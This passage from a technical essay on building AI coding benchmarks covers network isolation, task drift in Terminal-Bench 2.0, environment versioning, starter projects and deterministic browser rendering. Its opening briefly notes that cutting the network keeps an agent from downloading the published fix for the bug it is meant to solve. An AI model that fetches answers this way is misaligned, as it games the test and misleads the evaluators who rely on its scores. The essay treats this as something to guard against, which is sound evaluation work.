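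The obvious remedy is to cut the network connection, at least during grading. This also stops an agent from downloading the published fix for the bug it is supposed to solve. Ding and colleagues tested whether cutting the connection makes correct work fail, using patches that the official grader of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, had already accepted. Turning the network off changed the configuration for only their 59 Go patches, and all 59 still passed. The true rejection rate could still be as high as 4.95% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, if the patches are independent). On one other Go task, the reference solution failed without a network, so nobody could pass that task offline.

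An evaluator can repair such tasks by saving the packages that the reference solution needs and making them available offline. Ding and colleagues tried this on 11 Go tasks, chosen because the reference solution changes the project's dependencies. The reference solution passed on all 11, but the offline version rejected six of 15 patches by AI models that the normal grader had accepted. In one task, patches from three models used versions of a small library that the reference solution did not need, so those versions were missing. All six patches passed again once the researchers added the packages that each one required.

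The result shows that the usual check with the reference solution can miss the problem, so the evaluator should also try several other correct solutions, ideally from different models. Ding and colleagues chose the tasks to provoke the problem, so the result can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Benchmark makers call it task drift when a task changes because something outside it has changed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI review and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release, but within months it had more than 50 open defect reports from users.

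Buchanan and colleagues set up a workflow in which AI agents do most of the searching for defects in benchmark tasks and people make the decisions. One agent collects each task's files, records of earlier attempts by AI agents, and complaints from users. A second labels the task "no defect" or one of three kinds of defect, and proposes a repair. A third runs the reference solution and challenges the label. The agents cannot change the benchmark themselves, and a maintainer reviews each proposal.

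The maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. In 16 of them (57%) the instructions and the tests disagreed, in 12 (43%) the task had drifted, and in eight (29%) the environment or its limits on time and memory caused failures. Some tasks had two of these problems. The maintainers' release note lists nine cases of drift, compared with 12 in the paper.

The AI reviewers were least consistent about drift. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Among the cheaper models, kappa was about 0.6 for each of the other two kinds of defect but only 0.21 to 0.41 for drift. This makes sense, because a drifted task can have the same files as at release, while a package archive or website it depends on has changed. Running the reference solution makes the task use those outside resources, and a failure shows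 that something is wrong.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers. The cheaper models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old by now, and the researchers had turned off web search so that the models could not look up the users' complaints. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.80, though that figure covers all the labels together. Newer reviewers with internet access might be good at finding drift, but rerunning a known solution would still be a sensible first step because it is simple and doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement.

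Checking that the reference solution still passes can miss drift that makes a task too easy. Buchanan and colleagues write that every case of drift they found broke the reference solution. But in a task called overfull-hbox, a broken build left the verifier without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong output. A verifier that accepts everything would accept the reference solution too. Ding and colleagues guard against this by also submitting an empty patch, which has to fail.

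The 12 drifted tasks affected scores less than one might expect. Eight of them had no other defect. Their average pass rate, calculated from the paper's figures, was 44.8% before the repairs and 40.2% after, and only one task became easier for the models. For five of the eight, the paper lists the reference solution as the only part that needed repair. This is probably because a fixed script breaks when a download moves or a package changes, while an AI agent can work around the error. If so, reference solutions are useful for detecting drift but don't show how much it harms the models. Repairing tests that had rejected correct answers changed scores much more.

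### Environment fixes for one harness

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, had earlier published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai changed the environments of all 89 tasks and found that this alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, a gain of about five tasks.

Most of that gain probably has little to do with drift. Z.ai adapted the images to one harness, Claude Code. One fix was to install procps, a package of tools for managing running programs, because Claude Code crashed without it. A harness that does not need procps would not have had this problem. Part of the 5.5 points therefore came from a mismatch between Claude Code and the original images, which an evaluator could easily have mistaken for a weakness of the model. Terminal-Bench 2.1 avoids changes that serve a single harness.

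### What a working environment costs

All these controls depend on first building the environment, which for existing software projects is often the part of making a benchmark that takes the most work. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) started from about 50,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A program generated a Dockerfile from each project's configuration files, but only about 2% of the environments built successfully and ran the project's own tests correctly. Thirty experts then read the error logs and fixed what they could, adding roughly 100 images each and raising the share to about 8%, or 4,000 working images.

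The other 92% of candidates dropped out. The remaining projects are probably tidier than average, with fewer unusual dependencies, so a benchmark built this way may overstate how well models do on messy software. DepBench, which kept 4.4% of its candidates, has the same problem.

AI agents can build some of these environments. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 334 issues from 40 projects in nine languages. The model receives a project, a description of a problem and the correct fix, and has to write a Dockerfile and a test script. The test must fail before the fix and pass after it. The best of the ten models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded in 37.7% of cases. The most common failure was that the image did not build, which happened in 36% of attempts on average. Success varied widely by programming language and was highest for Go projects, at 54.5%.

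These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The surrounding program mattered more than the choice of model. The models averaged 30.6% with a system that sent errors back to the agents for repair, and 8.9% with one that had no automatic retries. On new projects, Vangala and Malik saw a similar benefit from feedback. Claude Code got 18% of its Java projects to run at the first attempt and all of them after repairs.

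### When the environment gets old

A drawback of freezing an environment is that it becomes outdated. A model trained on recent code may call a function that exists only in version 5 of a library, while the benchmark still uses version 4. An older model may use version 4 more reliably and score higher, even though most people now use version 5. None of the studies above measured how much this affects scores, but the C++ results show that a wrong assumption about the environment can have a large effect.

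Giving every model the same environment does not make the comparison neutral, just as it did not with the bare C++ image. The evaluator can help by stating the installed versions in the prompt. Agents that work in a terminal can also look them up, but a model that has to answer in a single call can get them only from the prompt. Leaving the versions unpinned would not solve the problem, because models would still encounter unfamiliar versions, and which ones would depend on the date of the test.

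The objection does show that a frozen environment needs a planned replacement. Another reason, according to Docker's documentation, is that an image with a fixed digest no longer receives security updates automatically. After updating the libraries, the evaluator has to rerun all the models in the comparison, because their old scores came from the old environment.

### Version numbers for benchmarks

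A benchmark that changes needs some way to tell users which old results are still valid. With its version 4.0, Terminal-Bench introduced a rule for this, based on the three-part version numbers of software libraries:

| Part that changes | What users should do with old results | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Rerun the models | New tasks, changed instructions, different tools, time or memory |
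| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Regrade the saved work | A corrected verifier |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Reuse the scores | Better documentation, a more stable reference solution |

Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and changed the time, memory and processor limits. Models have to run again after changes like these, so the new versioning rule did not allow the maintainers to call it 3.1. Version 2.1 changed instructions and memory limits, which would also have required a new first number, but it came out before the rule existed. Someone who applies the rule to it could wrongly conclude that regrading is enough to compare results from 2.0 and 2.1.

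Regrading takes much less compute than rerunning, but it is possible only if the evaluator saved what the verifier needs. For a web project, that could be the whole container, not just the source files.

The maintainers' list puts "pinning moving dependencies" in the third group, so users may keep their old scores when the maintainers lock the version of a package that had been free to change. This is fine only if the package has not changed since the first model ran. If it changed between the runs of two models, their scores were already not comparable, and reusing them carries the mismatch into the new version.

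## Fixed build settings and starter projects

Two evaluators can install identical packages in identical containers and still get different results from the same code if their build settings differ. A build setting is any decision about how code becomes a running program, unless the task asks the model to make that decision. Examples are the bundler's configuration, the compiler's flags, the folder layout, the file where the program starts, and the size and frame rate of the output.

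A decision such as the frame rate can be a build setting in one benchmark and part of the task in another. An evaluator who renders every model's animation at 30 frames per second has made it a build setting. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead states a frame rate in each task, and the model's own program has to produce it. Of 1,628 playable videos on the main group of tasks, 15 had the wrong frame rate, such as 24 instead of 30, and six had the wrong resolution. A shared renderer with fixed output settings would have prevented these mistakes, but it would also have hidden that some models make them.

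### Strict type checking

TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what kind of value each variable holds. These two lines look up the price of tea:

```ts
const prices = new Map([["tea", 3]]);
const tea: number = prices.get("tea");
```

The code works because the list contains tea and its price is 3. But `get` returns `undefined` for anything missing from the list. The compiler accepts the second line only if strict checking is off, because the result might not be a number. An evaluator can also skip the type checker. Vite, a popular build tool for web projects, strips out the type declarations without checking them, so a benchmark that runs only Vite would pass this code under either setting.

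A conversion without errors can therefore prove very little. *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation*, a 2026 study, converted five TypeScript files one at a time. Of their 18 imports, 13 pointed to files that did not exist. With one compiler option turned off, the compiler left all 13 out of its output and reported no errors.

Some benchmarks require both checks. *Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents MobileForge, a benchmark in which models rebuild 29 real mobile apps from screenshots. A project counts as built only if the type checker and Vite both finish without an error. All 174 projects, from six models, met this standard. The models worked as agents that could run both commands and repair what failed, and the checking phase used between 18% and 35% of their tokens. A strict setting therefore doesn't have to lower scores if the models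 can see the errors, though the runs use more tokens. A model with a single attempt can't make repairs, so a line like the one above can cause the whole project to fail.

### What a starter project leaves to the model

Evaluators usually fix the build settings by giving every model the same starter project, a folder of files and settings to fill in. Some projects leave the model little to fill in. The *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes projects in which one code file is empty. For each answer, the evaluator makes a fresh copy of the project and inserts the model's code.

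*1D-Bench* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to the model. In its 204 tasks, the model reproduces screens from online shopping apps in React. The starter project supplies the configuration and the locked packages, and the model writes the main file and a folder for each component. The prompt specifies the exact form of the import lines and forbids other frameworks. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) goes further by having the model create the starter project from Vite's public React template. Its prompt instructs the model to keep Vite's default configuration unless a change is necessary. Because the command in the prompt uses the latest version of the template, two models tested months apart may start from different files.

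The bundler also affects how serious a mistake is. In one run of 1D-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out two files that its code imported, a component for the bottom bar and a stylesheet for the submit button. The bundler stopped with two errors and produced no page. In plain HTML, a browser would have ignored the missing stylesheet and shown an unstyled button.

Models can often fix such mistakes when given error logs and screenshots. On the first attempt, 63.6% of GPT-5.2's projects rendered. After further rounds with this feedback, 93.2% did, and its final score rose from 49.8 to 79.1. All of Gemini 3 Pro's projects rendered on the first attempt, and its score stayed at about 79.5. First-attempt scores alone would therefore show a gap of about 30 points between two models that finished almost level.

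### One template for every dashboard

*MV-Bench* gives a model a screenshot of a dashboard, the data behind it and a description of how the charts should respond to each other, for instance that clicking a bar in one chart highlights related points in another. Every project, including the reference solutions, uses the same Vite template with React, TypeScript and D3, a library for drawing charts. The packages have fixed versions, the data comes as files at fixed paths, and there is no server or database that could fail to start. A model's project can therefore differ from the reference only in its views, layout and interaction logic.

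The dashboards come from Tableau, a commercial charting tool. The team had GLM 4.7 rewrite 157 of them as web projects, with up to three attempts each, and kept the 92 that used the right data, built without errors and displayed every chart. They then made another 956 by recombining the layouts, charts and data of these 92, for a total of 1,048. Because the team dropped dashboards that GLM 4.7 could not rebuild in React and D3, the benchmark probably leans towards those that suit these tools.

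The published results cover only 103 dashboards, 72 of the originals and 31 of the recombined ones:

| Model | Projects that run | Visual similarity | Correct data | Working interactions | Overall | Overall after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.2% | 75.5% | 21.7% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 77.7% | 76.4% | 17.8% | 7.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% | 74.9% | 21.4% | 10.8% | 25.3% | 34.8% |
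| GPT 5.4 | 86.4% | 69.9% | 8.9% | 7.0% | 25.3% | 27.3% |
| GLM 4.6V | 26.2% | 67.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 12.0% |

The three middle columns cover only the projects that ran, while the overall score counts the others as zero. The models were much better at copying a dashboard's appearance than at making it work. The shared template rules out some explanations for this gap, such as a broken server or a missing data file. Up to three rounds of repair made more projects run, but the interaction scores hardly changed.

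The order of the models is less certain. *MV-Bench* describes it as the same for original and recombined dashboards, but in its results Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fourth on the originals and first on the recombined ones, where it beat Kimi K2.5 by 27.8% to 27.4%. Thirty-one dashboards are too few to determine which order is right.

The template may also explain part of the low interaction scores. In D3, the programmer must write code to pass a selection from one chart to the next. In Vega-Lite, another charting tool, the programmer only declares that the charts share a selection, which may be easier for a model. The team lists this as a limitation but has not tested it. The fixed setup also affected which models took part. All of them ran through Anthropic's agent software, and the team left Gemini out of the main results because the tools for connecting it were unreliable.

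### Agents that choose their own renderer

VibeVideoBench, by Diao and colleagues, instead lets an agent use any rendering tool. The agent has one hour to write code that produces a finished video with sound. Nine systems, each a model in its own company's harness, attempted the same 239 tasks, for a total of 2,151 runs. They all worked in the same kind of container, with Python, Node.js, a browser and several graphics libraries already installed, and they could download more.

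The systems differed in how they most often drew images. Claude Opus 5.5 (54% of its runs), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (46%) and Gemini 4 Argon (42%) most often used Cairo, a library for two-dimensional vector graphics. GPT-5.6 Sol (55%), Kimi K3 (45%) and GLM-5.3-Flash (43%) most often computed the images in Python with the libraries PIL and NumPy. GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash drew in a browser in 52% to 60% of their runs, either in two dimensions or in three with the library three.js. Manim, a well-known tool for animated mathematics videos, appeared in only eight runs, so a benchmark that required it would test these agents on a tool they almost never use.

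The results differed by renderer. Quality scores run from 1 to 5, and a missing video counts as zero in the fourth column:

| Main renderer | Runs | Playable videos | Score, missing videos as zero | Score, playable videos only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 576 | 94% | 3.79 | 4.02 |
| Browser, 2D | 463 | 94% | 3.73 | 3.98 |
| PIL and NumPy | 524 | 90% | 3.49 | 3.88 |
| Blender (3D software) | 95 | 83% | 3.12 | 3.75 |
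| three.js | 473 | 82% | 3.00 | 3.67 |

The pass rates on a basic automatic check of the video file were 88% for Cairo, 85% for two-dimensional browser graphics and 78% for three.js. The gap between Cairo and three.js is 0.79 points overall but only 0.35 points among videos that play, so more than half of it comes from missing videos.

Diao and colleagues describe the pattern only as an association, because the choice of renderer depends on the system. If strong systems prefer Cairo, its average will be high even if it has no advantage as a tool, so the pattern alone doesn't show that agents should use it.

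A rough calculation from their tables suggests that the mix of systems explains only about 0.12 of the 0.79-point gap. If every run had scored its system's overall average, the Cairo runs would have averaged 3.60 and the three.js runs 3.49. The effect is small partly because GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, used three.js more often than most other systems.

The tasks are a more likely source of bias. An agent will tend to choose three.js when the video needs a three-dimensional scene, and such videos may be harder to make well with any tool. But three.js could also be a poor choice in this container, which has no graphics card and has to compute 3D images on the processor. Three.js runs hit the one-hour limit 28% of the time, compared with 9% for Cairo runs. Separating these explanations would require giving the same system the same task several times with a randomly assigned renderer,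 but the benchmark has only one scored run for each system and task.

### Arguments for fixed and free stacks

The main argument for a fixed stack is that it makes differences between models easier to explain. If two models fill in the same template, neither can score higher just because it chose a faster renderer. The main objection is that some models may have been trained on more code that uses the chosen stack.

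Web-Bench provides some evidence for the objection. Xu and colleagues set the same 20 tasks in four web frameworks. In React, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its thinking mode scored 65% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 40%. In Svelte, DeepSeek-R1 again scored 40%, but Claude scored only 25%, so an evaluator who had picked Svelte would have ranked the two models in the opposite order. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do well in React because it is the most widely used framework and therefore has the most training data. However, each framework had only one project and the count stopped at the first failure, so a single difficult task could cause a large drop in the score.

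*WebCompass* (2026) used more tasks and found a more uniform pattern. Four models did 180 tasks each in React, Vue and plain HTML. All four did best in plain HTML when writing or extending a page, but not when repairing one. The paper attributes this mostly to how the tasks and frameworks fit together rather than to traits of particular models. *DesignBench* (2025) found a similar pattern across nine models. Their plain HTML always compiled, but their Angular projects compiled only 60% to 70% of the time on average. A stack that is harder for every model lowers the scores but doesn't necessarily make the comparison unfair. However, these averages can hide changes in how individual models rank, so they only weaken the objection.

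The stack can also change what a model seems good at. In Cookie-Bench, Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher on static pages than on interactive ones in React (76.4 vs. 72.1), but lower in plain HTML (67.9 vs. 76.8). The difference in tools between the two settings may have contributed.

One argument for letting models choose their own stack is that choosing and configuring tools is part of programming. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026), a study of bugs in TypeScript projects, found that most recurring failures arise where components, build pipelines and dependencies meet, rather than in the program's own logic. A benchmark that supplies a working configuration tests much less of this part of the work. Someone who asks an agent for a video also rarely cares whether it uses Cairo or a browser, so it makes sense to hold the agent responsible for the choice.

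But a good result can also come from luck. The luck averages out over enough runs if an agent picks a different tool each time, but not if it has a fixed habit. An agent that nearly always draws in two dimensions will do well in a container without a graphics card, whether or not it noticed the card was missing. The same habit might hold it back on a machine that has one. Even when agents can choose their own renderer, the evaluator's choice of hardware and preinstalled tools favours some of them.

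A fixed stack is clearly the right choice for testing which model writes better React code, provided that the conclusion mentions React. When a customer is choosing an agent for a job, a free stack is closer to what they will experience. To claim that a model is better at web programming in general, an evaluator needs several fixed stacks and should report whether the models rank in the same order on all of them.

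### A good library that the template lacks

Suppose a model builds a dashboard and imports a popular icon library for its buttons. The library suits the job and the model uses it correctly, but the starter project doesn't include it. If packages are pinned and the model gets only one attempt, the build fails and the whole dashboard scores zero. An agent that is free to choose its own stack installs the library and continues.

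Import errors in general are common. According to *No More Import Errors* (2026), an earlier analysis of eight coding agents counted 1,515 of them, 23% of all errors and more than any other kind. All eight agents left some in their final answers. GPT-5.2 made import errors in 18 of 103 Java test-writing tasks. These counts also include plain mistakes. In Cookie-Bench, for example, 12 failures came from code that imported icons missing from the lucide-react library. That code would have failed in any environment, so these failures should count against the model.

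When a model imports a real library that the environment lacks, whether a zero is fair depends on what the model had been told. The prompt in 1D-Bench forbids other frameworks, so a model that imports one has ignored an instruction. *WebGen-R1* (2026) tells the model not to require packages that the environment lacks and refers it to the core files of the starter project. A zero is defensible in both cases, though it measures how well the model follows instructions more than its skill at building interfaces. If the prompt doesn't list the available packages, the model has to guess, as the agents did with the bare C++ image.

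The free stack avoids this unfair zero but makes the result harder to interpret, because part of the page's quality comes from the library's developers. Choosing a good library is a skill that deserves credit, but an evaluator comparing two pages can't tell how much of the difference in quality comes from the code the model wrote.

A compromise is to keep the starter project, list its packages in the prompt and let the model see build errors. The model can then replace a missing library with its own code, or install it if the rules allow. In Cookie-Bench's React setting, where agents could install packages and run the build, more than 94.9% of each model's projects ran. In *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 30% to 47% of general web projects failed to build, depending on the model. The benchmarks used different models and tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes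 from access to the build.

When a benchmark allows only one attempt, the evaluator can install the missing libraries afterwards, rebuild the failed projects and publish both sets of scores. If the models' order changes, the original ranking depended on which packages the template included.

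## Rendering without a screen

Once a web project builds without errors, the evaluator has to open it in a browser and take a screenshot to judge how it looks. Benchmarks normally use a headless browser, which is an ordinary browser, such as Chromium (the open-source basis of Google Chrome), running without a visible window. It works on a server with no screen, and the evaluator's program sets which page to open, what window size to simulate and when to take the screenshot. Two screenshots can differ even if the code, packages and build settings are identical, so a benchmark that scores them can give the same work two different scores.

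### From code to pixels

A browser turns code into an image in six steps:

1. Load. The browser reads the HTML file and fetches the scripts, style sheets, fonts and images that the page uses.
2. Run scripts. In a React project the HTML file is almost empty, and scripts create nearly everything on the page. Scripts can also read the clock, request random numbers and start animations.
3. Lay out. The browser calculates the position and size of every element, including where each line of text breaks.
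4. Paint. It converts the layout into a list of drawing commands, such as "fill this rectangle with blue". There are no pixels yet.
5. Rasterise. A rasteriser carries out the commands and computes the colour of each pixel, either on the graphics card or on the main processor.
6. Capture. The evaluator's program saves the finished image. For a video, it does this once per frame and then compresses the frames into a single file.

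When something on the page moves, the browser repeats the middle steps, often 60 times a second. A moving page therefore has no single correct picture, and the evaluator has to decide which moment to capture.

A small difference in an early step can also grow in later ones. Suppose a button's label is 196 pixels wide, in a 200-pixel column. If the server lacks the font and the browser substitutes one that is 5% wider, the label needs 206 pixels and wraps onto a second line. Everything below it moves down, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison shows differences over most of the page.

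### What can differ between two captures

| What differs | What can happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Browser version | A new release draws some elements slightly differently | Fix the exact version in the container image |
| Fonts | A substitute font is wider and text wraps | Install the same font files for every run |
| Text smoothing | Letters have coloured edges in one capture and grey edges in another | Use grey smoothing everywhere |
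| Graphics card and driver | Edges, shadows and 3D shading come out slightly different | Use a software rasteriser |
| Window size (viewport) | The page switches to its layout for phones | Fix the width and height |
| Pixel scale | A high-density setting doubles the image's width and height | Fix the scale, usually at 1 |
| Clock | An animation is further along, or the page shows another date | Fix the time, or pass it to the page |
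| Random numbers | Stars or particles land in other places | Use a generator with a fixed seed |
| Network files | An image is missing or a script has changed | Keep local copies and block the network |
| Moment of capture | The picture shows a half-loaded chart | Wait for a signal that the page is ready |

A software rasteriser is a program that computes pixels on the processor instead of the graphics card. SwiftShader, which comes with Chromium, is a common choice. Every server that uses it draws with the same program, whatever its graphics card.

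Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers, can set several of these controls in a few lines:

```js
const context = await browser.newContext({
  viewport: { width: 1440, height: 1000 },
  deviceScaleFactor: 1
});
const page = await context.newPage();
await page.clock.setFixedTime(new Date("2026-01-01T00:00:00Z"));
```

This fixes the window size, the pixel scale and the date that scripts on the page read, but it does not stop movement. Timers keep running, and animations written in CSS, the browser's styling language, follow the browser's own timeline. Playwright's screenshot command has an option that skips finite CSS animations to their end, but it does not affect animations that a script draws on a canvas, an area of the page where scripts can draw freely.

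The network is the hardest item to control when the page is a live website. In *XBIDetective*, Grewal, Graham and colleagues (2025) captured 1,052 websites in Firefox and Chrome to find pages that the two browsers draw differently. Screenshots from 271 of the sites were unusable, in some cases because the site blocked automated visitors. To identify moving elements, the team took five screenshots one second apart and overlaid them. This detects a rotating banner but misses content that changes only between visits, such as the background photo on one university's login page. A benchmark avoids most of these problems by requiring self-contained pages and blocking the network.

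Choosing when to capture a page is difficult because models write pages that take different amounts of time to load. If the evaluator always waits two seconds, a page that needs 2.1 seconds on a busy server can appear half empty. Waiting for a signal is safer, but the evaluator does not know in advance what each model will call its chart or how it will load the data. The evaluator can solve this by using the prompt to ask every model to set the same "ready" flag when the page is complete. If a model omits the flag, its page fails for a reason unrelated to the page's design, so the evaluator needs a fallback, such as capturing the page after a fixed wait.

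### A capture 80 milliseconds late

Suppose a task asks for a box that crosses 300 pixels in one second at a steady speed. A model might write:

```js
const start = performance.now();
function draw() {
  const seconds = (performance.now() - start) / 1000;
  box.style.left = 300 * seconds + "px";
  requestAnimationFrame(draw);
}
draw();
```

Suppose a function moves a box across the page at 300 pixels per second. On each frame, it reads the clock, moves the box to the right place and schedules another call for the next frame. The evaluator wants the picture at half a second, when the box should be 150 pixels from its starting point. If the server is busy and the capture happens 80 milliseconds late, the code calculates the position for 0.58 seconds and puts the box at 174 pixels. The picture is off by 24 pixels, although the code is correct.

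An error of this size can lower a score substantially. In *CodeCap-Bench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models recreate 323 short videos as code. One measure compares each object's position with the original, frame by frame, by dividing the area where the two positions overlap by the total area they cover. If the box is 100 pixels wide and stays at the same height, a 24-pixel shift leaves an overlap 76 pixels wide and a total 124 pixels wide. On a measure like this, a perfect animation would score 76/124, or 0.61, instead of 1.

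Averaging over more runs does not remove the error, because a busy server makes captures late but never early. The delay also causes larger errors in faster animations, which puts a model that writes fast motion at a disadvantage. A box that moves at 30 pixels per second would be only 2.4 pixels off. Running many captures at once on the same server can increase the delays.

### Drawing each frame from its time

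Seek-based rendering removes the error by asking the page for its state at a chosen time. The model writes a function that takes the time t as an input:

```js
function drawAt(t) {
  box.style.left = 300 * t + "px";
}
```

The evaluator calls `drawAt(0.5)`, waits for the browser to finish drawing and saves the image. The box is at 150 pixels whether drawing took five milliseconds or five seconds. In a video at 24 frames per second, frame n shows time t = n/24 seconds, so frame 12 shows the picture at half a second. Remotion, the renderer that Code2Video-Compass uses, works this way. Each component of the video receives the current frame number and calculates its appearance from that number.

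The method works only if the frame is a function of t. A program could instead add 5 pixels to the box's position every time the browser draws, which gives the right speed at 60 frames per second if the frames play in order. However, renderers often split a video among several browser pages to save time. A page that starts at frame 30 adds 5 pixels once and puts the box at 5 pixels instead of 150. Simulations, such as balls bouncing off each other, have the same problem because each state depends on the one before. The program can avoid this by rerunning the simulation from the beginning in fixed steps for every frame, though this takes longer.

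Random numbers can also make a frame's appearance depend on the order in which the renderer draws frames. A generator with a fixed seed produces the same sequence each time, but if the renderer draws frame 30 first, that frame gets the first numbers in the sequence. A program can avoid this by choosing all its random positions before drawing any frames, or by giving each frame or object its own seed.

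Seek-based rendering also requires the model to write its animation around the seek function, so a model that normally uses CSS animations may do worse than it would on an ordinary web page. The evaluator can instead replace the page's clock with a fake one and move it forward by 1/24 of a second before each capture. Scripts that read the clock then need no changes, but the evaluator has to control CSS animations and embedded videos separately.

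### When two frames have identical pixels

Even if the program draws the same thing at time t, the browser can produce slightly different pixels. *CodeReel* (Shen and Lu, 2026) describes precisely when this can happen. The paper presents a system of the same name that speeds up AI agents that make videos by writing code. In 123 recorded sessions, an agent built its film a median of ten times, and many frames stayed the same between versions. CodeReel stores finished frames and reuses them, which is safe only if the stored frame matches what a fresh render would produce.

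For each frame, CodeReel records the drawing commands and calculates a short key from them. Two frames with the same key have identical pixels under these conditions:

- The browser, the rasteriser, the frame size and CodeReel's own supporting code are the same.
- The frame depends only on its time, the source files and the images and fonts that they load. It does not use the real clock, unseeded random numbers or earlier frames. Shen and Lu credit this rule to Remotion.
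- The program draws only with functions that CodeReel can record.
- The rasteriser produces the pixels from the commands alone, regardless of what it drew before.

Different lists of commands must also not produce the same key by accident, and when CodeReel simplifies commands before calculating the key, it must not merge commands that the rasteriser draws differently.

Chromium does not always meet the condition that a frame must not depend on earlier drawing. One cause is subpixel text smoothing, which sharpens letters by separately using the red, green and blue strips that make up each pixel on most flat screens. Shen and Lu found that on Remotion pages with subpixel text, the same words at the same time could look slightly different depending on which frame the renderer had drawn just before. CodeReel avoids this by smoothing text only in shades of grey.

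A 2D canvas can also keep internal state from earlier drawing, so CodeReel clears that state before every frame by shrinking each canvas to zero and restoring its size. SwiftShader alone does not guarantee identical pixels. When Chromium sent 2D canvases through SwiftShader as if it were a graphics card, the pixels again depended on earlier drawing. CodeReel therefore uses SwiftShader only for WebGL, the browser's interface for 3D graphics, and has Chromium draw 2D canvases directly on the processor.

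With these measures in place, Shen and Lu compared 1,023,902 frames from successive versions of films with fresh renders. Every frame matched, including the more than one third that CodeReel had reused. For 12 films that an agent made in Remotion, 175 of the 192 finished versions matched a fresh render exactly over three replays. The other 17 came from one session, and Remotion's own renderer draws that session's film differently from run to run. An evaluator therefore can't assume that generated code follows the rules, even in a framework designed around them.

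CodeReel has a test for this that a benchmark could copy. It renders one frame from every scene twice, in a different order each time, and checks whether the results match. It also reports any drawing code that reads the real clock or uses unseeded random numbers.

The comparison has to be exact, because similarity scores can miss real changes. In one film, the agent added "than the strong machine" to the caption "the weak machine is about 4× slower". The old and new frames had a structural similarity of 0.993, on a scale where 1 means identical. About a third of all frames changed by an edit scored above 0.99 against the frame they replaced.

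Matching frames can still produce different video files. In CodeReel, the video encoder's output depends on where the system cuts the film into segments and how many processor cores the machine has. An evaluator who needs exact repetition should grade the captured frames, or fix the encoder settings and the number of cores as well.

Rendering every frame of one 1,885-frame film, about a minute of video, from scratch took two and a half minutes of processor time, or 81 milliseconds per frame. Reusing frames shortened the agents' waiting time by only 6% on 32 cores and 14% on eight. On 32 cores, most of CodeReel's improvement came from running its checks in parallel and usually starting the render alongside them. A benchmark that renders each finished video once would save even less by reusing frames, but it would still benefit from the rules that make the pixels repeatable.

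### Two published sets of controls

In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a program that draws WebGL graphics on the processor. To compare its images with Chromium's, the team had to keep everything else the same. *Pixels or Code?* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,573 tasks, each of which pairs a picture of a chart, diagram, web page or document with a request for a change, such as moving a threshold from 80 to 90. Some systems answer with a new image, and others write code that the evaluator renders. The table compares the browser settings that the two papers list.

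| Setting | Huang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Chromium 153.0.8010.12 | Chromium, no version listed |
| Window | 800 × 500 pixels | 1440 × 1000 pixels, with a capture of the full page |
| Pixel scale | 1 | Not listed |
| Rasteriser | SwiftShader for the reference images | Not listed |
| Time | Fixed at zero | Not listed |
| Random numbers | Fixed seed | Not listed |
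| Outside files | Checksums recorded | None allowed |
| Moment of capture | After the files have loaded and two animation frames have run | Not listed, with a limit of 60 seconds |

Huang and colleagues' captures use a random number generator that starts with s = π/4, returns the fractional part of 10,000 × sin(s), and adds 1 to s for the next number. The first two values are always about 0.068 and 0.613. The value each call receives depends on the order of the calls, but this is not a problem here because each capture shows only the opening moment of a scene.

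The team also used checksums to confirm that both renderers received the same camera position, shapes and colours, so the renderer is the most likely cause of any remaining difference. The average difference was 1.3% of the full colour range in one scene and 9.8% in the other. The comparison covers only two scenes, with one frame each, and the captures leave out the page's text labels, which avoids most font problems.

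An earlier test in the same project produced a false failure because the environments didn't match. The test compared the new renderer's output with stored reference images and passed a scene if fewer than 0.1% of its pixels differed noticeably. In one scene, the new renderer's output differed from Chromium's in only 0.053% of pixels, but both differed from the stored image in about 22.4%, so Chromium would also have failed the test. An evaluator can avoid such false failures by rendering the reference solution again in the same environment as the models' work.

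Guo and colleagues list fewer settings, but their evaluator renders the final code again after the model finishes. Agents can preview their work with any tool, but only the evaluator's render counts. The list doesn't include the browser version. This is a small problem when comparing models whose code was rendered in the same browser at the same time, but a more serious one for someone who adds a new model a year later, since a newer Chromium could change the images.

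The missing clock and random-number settings matter mostly for the 526 web-page tasks, especially dashboards, because their charts often animate when the page opens. The other 1,047 tasks use Graphviz, LaTeX or Python, which usually draw a still image without a browser. Their settings include a resolution of 600 dots per inch for Graphviz and LaTeX, and a list of permitted packages for LaTeX and Python.

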